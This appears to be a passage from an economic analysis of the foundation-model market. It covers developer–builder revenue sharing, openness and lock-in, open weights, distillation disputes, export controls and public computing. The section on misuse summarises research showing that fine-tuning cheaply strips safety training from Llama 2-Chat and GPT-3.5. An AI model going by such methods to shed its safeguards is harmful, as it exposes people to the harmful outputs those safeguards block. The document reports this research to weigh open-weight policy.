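In March 2026, Grogan declared the foundation model era over. On this view, pretraining gives a developer no lasting protection from competitors, who can reproduce the result cheaply. Most of the profit will instead go to companies that build applications. Grogan contrasts DeepSeek-R1's reported training cost of less than $6 million with a 2024 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that leading models would soon cost $5 billion to $10 billion to train. Grogan also points out that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 and relied more on post-training.

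The DeepSeek comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure covers only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Post-training can also be expensive. If developers spend billions on reinforcement learning and experiments instead of pretraining, F is still high, and a small company still cannot pay it. The measured lag supports a weaker version of Grogan's claim, that a lead in capability lasts months rather than years.

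Grogan also argues that circular financing has inflated the value of model developers. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which then bought chips and cloud services from Amazon. By February 2026, Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, using its own assumptions rather than a market price. This is a fair reason to distrust such valuations, but circular financing cannot explain Anthropic's revenue from customers, which has grown rapidly since Grogan's paper appeared. So far, application companies have not displaced the leading developers.

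Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, draws the opposite conclusion about a financial collapse in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warning that dominant firms could absorb their rivals, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first. After the American panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, and bankers combined many of them into larger systems.

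The entry condition shows how this could happen in AI. If customers suddenly spent less, M would fall, and developers without savings or another business could no longer pay for their next model. Richer competitors could then hire their researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made comparable deals with Adept and Character.ai the same year. Korinek and Vipra suggest that these smaller companies had recognised how few developers the market could support. But a collapse would also leave behind published weights and cheap chips, which would help companies that are content with less advanced models.

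Concentration could also increase without a collapse. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to gain a larger share of the world's computing power because their revenue was growing so fast. It did not rule out a recovery by Google DeepMind or Meta. It thought Chinese developers were unlikely to narrow the gap in computing power much within two or three years, because American export controls limited their access to chips and Chinese factories could not yet replace those chips. It was much less certain about the longer term.

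In the most extreme forecast, AI helps to develop its successors. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one, until its competitors can no longer catch up. Such a developer could dominate the market even if training costs stopped rising. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

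If this loop were already strong, the leaders should be moving further ahead. Epoch AI estimated the general lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka put it at three months in December. The methods differ, and the leaders' unreleased models could be further ahead, but customers have not yet seen the gap widen.

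## How prices and openness divide the gains between model developers and application builders

In the earlier example with 10,000 tasks, the developer's fee could fall anywhere between $10,000 and $230,000 per builder. The fee depends largely on what each side could do without the other. A builder might switch to another model or train its own, and a developer might sell directly to the builder's customers.

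### The fine-tuning game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model the relationship as a three-step game. A developer (the "generalist") and several builders (the "specialists") first agree on δ, the share of each builder's revenue that goes to the developer. The developer then decides how good to make the base model. Finally, each builder decides how much to improve the model for its own field.

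In a simple version, a product of quality q earns revenue q. Reaching base quality b costs the developer b², and raising the quality from b to q costs a builder (q − b)², so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. A builder keeps 1 − δ of its revenue and stops improving its product when 2(q − b) = 1 − δ, the point where a little more quality would cost as much as it brings in. It therefore adds (1 − δ)/2, however good the base model is. The developer earns δ from each of n builders for every unit of base quality, so it invests until 2b = nδ. This gives:

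Base quality: b = nδ/2

Final quality: q = nδ/2 + (1 − δ)/2

If the developer and each builder split revenue evenly, base quality is 0.25 and final quality is 0.5 with one builder. These rise to 2.5 and 2.75 with ten builders, and to 25 and 25.25 with a hundred. Reuse makes the developer invest more because one improvement earns money in every field. Each builder's profit also rises, from 0.19 with one builder to 1.31 with ten, although it still keeps half of its revenue and does the same amount of work.

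With ten builders, the developer's share has these effects:

| Developer's share | Final quality | Developer's profit | Each builder's profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.8 | 0.96 | 11.4 |
| 47% | 2.63 | 6.9 | 1.32 | 20.0 |
| 91% | 4.59 | 21.1 | 0.42 | 25.2 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 |

Builders earn the most when the developer gets about 47% of the revenue. They would give up that much even if they could set the terms, because a developer with no share has no reason to make a good base model. With n builders whose costs equal the developer's, the share they would choose is (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which approaches one half as n grows. (The appendix of *Fine-Tuning Games* prints twice this figure, apparently by mistake, since it conflicts with the paper's result for a single builder.) Total profit is highest when the developer gets n/(n + 1), or 91% here, but each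 builder then earns less than a third of what it would at 47%.

A developer that could dictate the terms might also choose to share revenue with builders, because it gains from their work. Under Laufer and colleagues' formula, the developer would keep two-thirds of the revenue if there were one builder that could improve quality at half the developer's cost. With ten builders, it would keep all the revenue unless their costs were less than a tenth of its own. Wide reuse therefore creates more profit to divide but weakens the developer's reason to share any of it.

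Competition could change this result considerably. The game has only one developer, and a builder that rejects its terms earns nothing, but a real builder can often use another model. Laufer and colleagues describe possible agreements for dividing the profit but don't predict which one the two sides will choose.

### Which builders improve the model

In the simple version, every builder makes some improvement unless the developer takes all the revenue, because the first small step costs almost nothing. With more general costs, Laufer and colleagues find three kinds of builder. Contributors improve the model, free-riders sell it as it is but still pay the developer its share, and abstainers do not use it.

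Suppose an unmodified model would earn $1 million a year in some field and the developer takes 40%, leaving the builder $600,000. The builder has to consider whether that covers the cost of offering the product at all, including any insurance and official approval, and whether another dollar spent on improvement would bring in more than a dollar after the developer's share.

| Cost of offering the unmodified product | Revenue from the next $1 of improvement | Builder's choice |
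|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $2.00, of which it keeps $1.20 | Contribute |
| $200,000 | $1.20, of which it keeps $0.72 | Free-ride |
| $800,000 | $1.20, of which it keeps $0.72 | Abstain |
| $800,000 | $2.00, of which it keeps $1.20 | Contribute or abstain |

In the last case, the builder contributes only if a larger investment would eventually bring in enough to cover the $800,000 as well. If the developer's share fell to 10%, the free-rider would keep $1.08 of each extra $1.20 and would start to improve the product. A high share can therefore discourage some of the work that makes the developer's model useful in new fields.

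### Fees for fine-tuning and fees for use

Model developers usually charge fees instead of taking a share of revenue. OpenAI, for example, once charged $6 per million tokens to fine-tune its Davinci model and $12 per million to use the fine-tuned model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models both fees in a market with one developer and two competing builders, such as two companies that sell assistants for lawyers. The developer sets its fees first. Each builder then decides how much data to use for fine-tuning, which determines the quality of its product, and finally sets its price.

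If customers can compare prices more easily, application builders have to charge less. Improving quality then earns them less, so they buy less fine-tuning, and the model developer lowers the fine-tuning fee to win back some of that business. The lower fee can raise builders' profits overall, even though their prices have fallen. If customers can compare quality more easily, builders buy more fine-tuning and the developer raises the fee. Consumers and the developer always gain from this, while builders always lose.

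Builders can also lose when computing becomes cheaper. Qian and colleagues find that the developer and consumers always benefit, but builders' profits fall if computing is still fairly expensive. The fine-tuning fee drops, so both builders use more data and spend more on preparing it. Their products improve and attract more use, which lets the developer charge more for each use. Because fine-tuning is still expensive, the builders buy little of it, and the lower fee saves them too little to offset the higher data and usage costs.

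These effects complicate policy. Rules that make prices easier to compare help consumers only if computing or data preparation is expensive. When both are cheap, consumers lose more from the drop in quality than they gain from lower prices. Subsidies for computing have the opposite limitation, and benefit consumers by more than they cost only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap. (One paragraph of advice in the paper reverses these two conditions, but its propositions and abstract agree.)

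Qian and colleagues assume the developer has no competitors, so it can raise fees in ways that might drive real customers away. But developers with competitors can still charge far more than it costs to run their models, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026.

### Lock-in and the choice of openness

A developer can also influence builders by choosing how much to publish. Xu and colleagues use "openness" to mean whatever makes a model easier to adapt, including its weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. In their economic analysis, an incumbent developer first sets a fee and a level of openness, and a builder adapts the developer's model. In a second period, another developer (the entrant) offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the builder chooses between the two models.

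The builder's cost of reaching quality Q depends on the period and the model:

First period, incumbent's model: cQ² / (1 + η)

Second period, incumbent's model: cQ² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

Second period, entrant's model: cQ² / [(1 + η)(1 + η₂)]

Here c sets the general level of costs, η is the incumbent's openness in the first period, and Q₁ is the quality the builder reached in that period. The number k measures how much the builder's experience with the incumbent's model reduces the cost of adapting it again. Both developers choose the same openness, η₂, in the second period because they face no later competition.

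The material the incumbent publishes in the first period makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, because the builder can reuse tools and test routines. The builder's experience makes only the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt. Both developers charge the same low fee in the second period, so the builder stays with the incumbent if kQ₁ is at least as large as η. The builder is locked in without any contract or exit fee, because switching would require it to learn how another model behaves.

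The incumbent has three possible strategies:

- Harvest: it charges a high fee, publishes as much as possible, and lets the builder leave in the second period.
- Defend: it charges a high fee but publishes less, so that the entrant's model remains harder to adapt.
- Dominate: it charges a low fee, which encourages the builder to use the model heavily and gain experience with it. The incumbent can then publish more without losing the builder.

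The best strategy depends on k. With the numbers that Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their results, the outcomes are:

| | k = 0.15 | k = 0.21 | k = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's strategy | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness (maximum 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.36 | 1.41 |
| First-period quality | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Second-period quality | 14.1 | 7.6 | 13.6 |
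| Incumbent's total profit | 7.8 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Builder's total profit | 35.5 | 19.3 | 42.7 |

The builder does worst when lock-in is moderate, because the incumbent then restricts openness and still charges a high fee. When lock-in is strong, the incumbent cuts its fee to win future business, and the builder earns more than it would if it were free to leave. This gain depends on the entrant competing in the second period, which keeps the incumbent's later fee low.

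### The openness trap

If a government requires the incumbent to be fully open, nothing changes under Harvest, because the incumbent is already fully open. Under Defend, the requirement makes the model easier to adapt and leaves the first-period fee unchanged, so society gains. The builder's profit in the example rises from 19.3 to 35.5.

The requirement can backfire if the incumbent would otherwise choose Dominate. Full openness makes the entrant's model so attractive that the builder will leave even if the incumbent offers a low fee, so the incumbent raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. At k = 0.26, quality falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises only from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. The combined benefit to both developers, the builder and its users falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

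With these numbers, the trap is rare. The incumbent chooses Dominate when k is above about 0.237, but the requirement does harm only when k is above about 0.257. The analysis stops at k = 0.267 because beyond that even full openness might not make the builder leave. The requirement is harmless or beneficial across about 96% of the range analyzed, though the share would differ with other numbers.

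The trap also depends on several assumptions:

- The builder's experience does not carry over to another model. When Xu and colleagues let some of it carry over, the trap could disappear.
- The incumbent's published material makes the entrant's model much easier to adapt. If it helps only a little, the trap can disappear as well.
- The two models are equally capable, so the builder chooses between them only on fees and adaptation costs.
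- The incumbent can choose only a high or a low fee, and the builder considers only its current profit when deciding how much to invest.
- The entrant arrives whatever the incumbent does. If entry is costly, full openness can make it worthwhile, and the extra competition can leave society better off.

The EU AI Act requires documents and training-data summaries, which is far short of full openness and would help a competitor much less than weights and tools. The result is a good reason to consider how fees will respond to a disclosure rule, but it is not evidence that the existing rules do harm.

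A subsidy for using AI models can have a similar effect. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the fees are 0.8 and 2.5, and the government pays 0.5 toward the fee for each use. For some values of k, the subsidy makes the incumbent switch from Dominate to Defend, so the builder pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8 without it. At lower values of k, the incumbent switches from Defend to Harvest, and the builder, its users and both developers all gain, before counting the cost to the government.

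### Openness as a business strategy

A developer can publish its weights and earn money from something else, as Alibaba does with cloud services and Meta did with advertising. Meta changed its approach twice in 2026. On 8 April it introduced Muse Spark through its own applications and a paid service, without downloadable weights (Xu and colleagues). In September it would not say whether it would release the weights of version 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it announced a version that anyone could download (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the companies distributing it (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). But Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary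 (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

Meta's openness fell and then partly recovered, as openness does in Xu and colleagues' model when k increases. This supports the model only weakly, because nothing suggests that builders' experience with Llama had become harder to transfer. Meta also earned little from licensing Llama, so it had few future fees to protect by restricting access.

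More likely, Meta charges for a model when builders cannot get anything as good for free. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open by far the strongest American open-weight model at the time, but places it behind the best Chinese ones. Meta could therefore expect to lose few fees by giving it away. Xu and colleagues' economic model does not include this option, because both developers' AI models are equally capable and neither developer has a better one to sell separately.

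Muse Spark Open limits what any developer can charge builders for a model of similar quality, but it limits the price of Muse Wonder much less.

### Developers that compete with their customers

An application builder's terms can change suddenly when its supplier is also a competitor. In February 2025, Anthropic introduced its own programming assistant, Claude Code, while also selling access to Claude to other companies that made programming assistants, including Windsurf. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with only a few days' notice. Windsurf could still buy some access through other companies.

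A developer with its own application has two advantages over the builders it supplies. If negotiations with a builder fail, the developer still has income from its own application, so it can hold out for better terms. It also pays only the running cost of its model, while builders pay the full fee. Suppose a builder sells an assistant for $20 a month and pays the developer $15 for each user, although serving that user costs the developer only $5. The developer could sell its own assistant for $14 and still make $9 on each user. If the builder matched that price, it would lose at least $1 a month on each user.

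But the developer was already making $10 on each of the builder's users, so it would earn less by taking them at $14. Undercutting the builder makes sense only if it also attracts users of other developers' models, or if the developer expects to raise its price later. Undercutting also gives every other builder a reason to look for a different supplier. This protects builders somewhat, but only while a competing developer has a model nearly as good.

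### Builders that train their own models

Some builders have responded by becoming model developers. Cursor built its programming assistant business partly on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026, it began working with SpaceXAI to train models. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) describes that model as intended to rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Cursor was now competing with its suppliers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026).

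The price suggests that a company can become very valuable while paying others for its most important component, though it also reflects Cursor's own training work and whatever SpaceX hoped to gain from owning the company. Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. So even one of the most successful application companies chose to join a developer instead of paying for all that computing itself.

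Xu and colleagues also analyse this kind of vertical integration, in which a developer and a builder become one company. The builder no longer pays a fee for each use, so it invests more in adaptation. But in the main version of their economic model, the builder can use only its owner's AI model, even if another would be cheaper to adapt. In their example with k = 0.15, a merger raises first-period quality from 3.1 to 6.3 but lowers second-period quality from 14.1 to 12.1. Stronger lock-in makes a merger more beneficial, because the builder would have stayed with the same AI model anyway. A merged company that can still use other developers' models for some of its work avoids part of the loss. Cursor's customers therefore have a stake in whether it keeps offering models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its announcement of the sale did not mention whether it would.

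Companies that pretrain alone risk spending money on a model that a better one soon replaces. In 2023, Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-weight model for finance using about 1.3 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.6 million at $2 each. Researchers found the same year that GPT-4, a general model, did better on several financial tests. Databricks, which sells data software, bought the model developer MosaicML in 2023 and reportedly spent about $10 million training its model DBRX. About three weeks after DBRX came out, Meta released a stronger model, Llama 3, for free. The start-up Reflection began with programming agents, then raised $2 billion in 2025 to train open-weight models. Lambert reports that Meta released the weights of a better model, Muse Spark Open, before Reflection could release those of its first model, Beam.

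The costs explain why so few builders pretrain a leading model. A builder that pays $300 million a year in fees, and could run an equally good model of its own for half that, would save $150 million a year by switching. But in the earlier example, developing a leading model cost $2.25 billion, including research. If the model stayed competitive for a year, developing it would be worthwhile only for a builder paying at least $4.5 billion a year in fees. If the builder instead spent $50 million on further training of an existing open-weight model, and the result was good enough, it would be $100 million better off in the first year.

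Pretraining makes more sense for a builder whose data is unlike anything the available models were trained on, as with the headband sleep recordings, especially if a small model is enough.

A builder that is able to train its own model can also benefit even if it never trains one. If its supplier believes it might leave and cuts fees by 20% to keep it, the builder with the $300 million bill saves $60 million a year.

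## Ways to get a strong pretrained model without paying for pretraining

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a leading model, and most builders would lose money by trying. They can still get a capable model by paying for access to one, downloading one, or training their own on another model's answers. Some can also use publicly funded computers or a model funded by a government or non-profit. These routes give users very different degrees of control.

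| Route | What the user can inspect | What the user can change | What the user keeps | Who pays the fixed cost | What the user can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | The model's outputs | Prompts, and sometimes weights through a fine-tuning service | Prompts, data and test cases | The developer, which tries to recover it through fees | Access, or the version it relies on |
| Open weights | The weights, but seldom the training data | The whole model | The downloaded copy | The developer, often from another business | Later versions, and possibly legal permission |
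| Distillation | Its own model, but only the outputs of the stronger one | Its own model | Its own model and the collected answers | The stronger model's developer, plus whoever pretrained the model being improved | Access to the stronger model |
| Public computing | Anything it trains | Anything it trains | The results | Taxpayers and companies that donate computing | Computing time, when the project ends |
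| Publicly funded open model | Often the weights, data and code | The whole model | Everything it downloads | Taxpayers and donors | Later versions, if funding stops |

### Paid access

Paid access has the lowest upfront cost. Notion, for example, builds AI agents into its workplace software with Anthropic's Claude models, as Xu and colleagues describe. A builder with paid access can test how the model responds, but cannot examine its weights or find out exactly what data it was trained on.

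The developer can also withdraw the model, which is a particular problem for scientists who need to repeat an experiment. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about 100 papers. It restored their access after they complained.

Governments can also cut off customers' access to a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign entities from using two AI models, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from a Shenzhen city agency. A foreign company that relied on either model would have had to replace it, regardless of its contract with the developer.

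### How much people reuse open weights

Alibaba's Qwen models have more published derivatives than any other model family. In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 of them in August 2026, 4.7 times as many as for Meta's Llama. People added 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of the year, or about 40,000 in total.

Other counts use different definitions. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that, as of mid-2025, more than 113,000 models used Qwen as their base and more than 200,000 collections of model files were tagged Qwen. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives, but it may be using a looser definition.

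The number of derivatives is only a rough guide to the number of working products. It includes compressed copies that need less memory and experiments that nobody uses, but it leaves out versions of Qwen that companies adapt privately. Even so, if only one in 300 of the published derivatives replaced a separately built system, that would be about 500 systems, more than the 435 needed to justify a $100 million model in the earlier example. However, Alibaba has released more than 460 models, and their combined cost may be much higher than $100 million.

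### Who pays for models that developers give away

Alibaba charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud service, though they can also run the models elsewhere. Suppose training a model costs $500 million, and all the companies hosting it, including the developer, together earn $1 billion more than they spend on running it. The developer recovers its training cost only if it earns at least half of that $1 billion. Its rivals can undercut it because they didn't pay for training.

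A licence can limit this problem. Meta's Llama licences, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. But a stricter licence makes a model less useful as a shared foundation, and a developer may struggle to enforce it abroad.

Some companies benefit from open models without selling access to them. Fortune (2026) points out that wider use of open-weight models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia. A chip maker might therefore pay for a model that loses money if it expects to sell enough extra hardware. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in 2025 but kept its best models closed so that it could charge for them. Any of these companies can stop releasing open models when it no longer benefits from them.

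### The July 2026 letter and the risk of misuse

In July 2026, American officials were considering a ban on Chinese AI models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman indicated that he opposed it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke out against it while sharing an open letter supporting open weights, according to Fortune (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

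The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training them or paying frontier prices for every task. They also expect open weights to increase competition and reduce dependence on a single supplier. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to invest in shared datasets and tools. They do not propose how to fund the next generation of open models.

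The main objection to releasing a model's weights is misuse. A developer can close the account of a customer who writes malware with its model, but it cannot stop someone from doing the same with a downloaded copy. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used a single chip to make Meta's model comply with almost all the harmful requests in their tests.

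The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many independent researchers can examine an open one.

This reply is strongest for cybersecurity, because a defender can use the same model to find a software flaw and then repair it. It is weaker for biological weapons. An attacker can download a model in hours, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months or years.

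The signatories are right that closed models are not automatically safe. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service. But OpenAI could block such a customer or change the service, and a developer can do neither once people have downloaded the weights.

The additional risk from releasing a model also depends on what is already available. A release slightly weaker than existing open models adds little risk, while the first open model with a dangerous new ability could add a great deal. A developer could deliberately lengthen the usual delay between closed and open models for such abilities.

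### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If a company has access to the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words, it can train the student to match them. Given "my dog is", a teacher might assign 20% to "hairy", 15% to "friendly" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". These probabilities give the student much more information than the single word that followed in the original text. A customer of a closed model usually gets only text, so it trains the student on the teacher's written answers instead.

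The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this method in 2025 with its own R1 model as the teacher. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam, compared with 47.0% for the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. A smaller model can therefore gain more from a strong teacher's solutions than from its own trial and error, and the company training it avoids paying for those attempts.

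Developers can also buy a model's answers once and train on them as often as they like. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original research and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

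### What distillation does to the incentive to invest

Romer's analysis implies that a developer will invest in a model only if it can exclude people who do not pay. Distillation makes that harder, because a customer can save the model's answers and use them to train a competing model, even if the weights stay on the developer's servers. The customer pays for running the original model and perhaps a little towards its development.

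Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a developer spends $2.25 billion on a model and earns an extra $500 million a month until a competitor matches it. With a seven-month lead, the developer makes a profit of $1.25 billion. If distillation shortens the lead to four months, it loses $250 million. Investors who expected this would have less reason to finance the model. Application builders would gain from the earlier competition, but might later have fewer or weaker models to choose from.

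This effect is hard to see in spending so far. Anthropic's computing costs have roughly quadrupled each year, including the period when US authorities say Chinese companies were distilling its models. But spending might have grown faster without distillation, and a few years of rapid growth do not show what companies would do in a slower market.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. Enforcing this restriction can make the service worse for honest users. For example, a developer might hide a model's reasoning to prevent copying, which makes it harder for customers to check an answer.

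### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests across cloud providers, used resellers known as "transfer stations" to avoid restrictions on users in China, and bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

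The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to the scale of its use and to violations of developers' terms. They recommend that American companies monitor accounts for unusual activity, share information, and subtly alter the responses they send to suspected distillers. An ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation could then get worse answers without knowing it.

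The Chinese government rejects the accusations. American officials had threatened investigations and sanctions over distillation before the September advisory, and China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied in July that the United States was stigmatizing Chinese companies on "groundless pretexts". AsiaOne reports that at a meeting in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The signatories of the open letter also defended ordinary distillation as widely used, while supporting targeted measures against unlawful extraction from closed models.

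The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy, and an American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

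At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, a company distilling another model would pay $150,000 for 10 billion tokens. Those tokens are only 0.025% of the 40 trillion in the earlier example of a pretraining run, so the company would still have to pretrain a model itself or use someone else's. But post-training can improve a model greatly with comparatively little data, and distilled answers are especially useful for it.

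Some details in the agencies' account are doubtful. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and months after the original R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates still do not fit. The broader accusation could still be true, but the list of models is poor evidence about how DeepSeek trained the original R1.

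Training the same base model with and without the American models' answers would measure the benefit of distillation much more clearly. Even a large benefit would not mean that distillation alone was enough, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their research computing on work other than final training runs.

### China's proposed limits on exporting models

Chinese developers now supply many of the strongest open-weight models, so developers in other countries also depend on Chinese policy. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in large models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when people access them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through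 open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

Under that exemption, a builder could keep using technology in the Qwen or DeepSeek weights that was already public. Access to new releases is less certain. The draft provides automatic licences for eligible open-source releases, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data. The draft would also ban exports of core technology for agents that serve national defence or other central state functions.

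The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse. Developers must register certain transfers until the final rules take effect. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with Chinese state television.

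The larger risk for foreign builders may be that Chinese authorities keep the best new models in China. Reuters reported in July that the authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The exemption for public technology would not help foreign builders get those models.

### Public computing in the United States and Europe

Public computing lets universities and small companies run experiments they could not otherwise afford. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which provides computers, data and models to researchers and teachers. By the autumn of 2025, it had supported more than 400 research teams. Companies contributed some of the resources, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft.

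A federal task force had recommended a much larger programme, costing $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic would spend that much on computing in about 24 days at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

The European Union's AI Factories combine supercomputers with training and technical help. By October 2025, the EU had selected 19 of them in 16 countries. The EU and its member states planned to invest about €10 billion in these centres and their computers between 2021 and 2027, which is not far from Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter.

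Small companies can use the AI Factories for free. One application route offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, worth $100,000 at $2 an hour. That is enough for 25,000 two-hour LoRA runs like the one described earlier, but less than a two-thousandth of the 112 million chip-hours in the large pretraining example.

The size of public computers shows how far they are from the leading developers. The table assumes that each machine could devote all its chips to that example run and use them equally well:

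| Computing resource | Approximate number of chips | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, a Texas machine used in the US pilot | 600 | 21 years |
| Alps, Switzerland's public supercomputer | 10,750 | 14 months |
| JUPITER, the German supercomputer linked to an AI Factory | 24,000 | 6 months |
| OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100 equivalents | Less than 3 days |

No public computing centre could reasonably shut out all its other users for six months, and OpenAI would not stop serving customers to finish a pretraining run in three days. Public machines are much better suited to fine-tuning, testing and smaller pretraining projects, which are also what most academic researchers need.

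Governments could also use this spending to influence the market. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, recommends attaching structural conditions to public AI money. For example, a government might require the projects it funds to publish their models or to avoid depending on a single cloud company. Gahntz also argues that suppliers of chips and computing benefit in all four market futures he considers. Public computing can therefore help builders while leaving them and the government dependent on Nvidia.

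### Publicly funded and non-profit models

Swiss public institutions went further and pretrained a complete model, Apertus. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the prices used earlier, that much computation would cost about $14 million, not counting staff or preliminary experiments.

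The larger pretrained Apertus model averaged 67.5% on a group of general language tests that its developers ran, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. Meta had released that Llama model 14 months earlier, along with a much larger one, so the Swiss institutions behind Apertus could have downloaded Llama for free if they had only wanted a capable model.

Apertus is more useful to people who need to know why a model behaves as it does. Its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights, and excluded from the data websites whose owners had objected to AI training. A researcher can search the data for the answers to a test, or trace a harmful association to its possible source. Researchers can't do this with most commercial open-weight models, because the developers keep the training data private.

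The American non-profit Ai2 is similarly open with its Olmo models. In March 2025, a 32-billion-weight version scored higher on average than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then eight months old, on a set of tests that Ai2 chose. That August, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for science. Ai2 also shares practical knowledge that companies often keep to themselves. At a public event, for example, its research lead, Iz Beltagy, explained what scaling a large training run requires (Ai2, 2026).

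Both projects show that public or charitable money can produce good models for a small fraction of a commercial developer's budget. However, their models had not matched the most capable models, and a model stops being useful for many tasks unless someone keeps paying for new versions.

### Languages with little text

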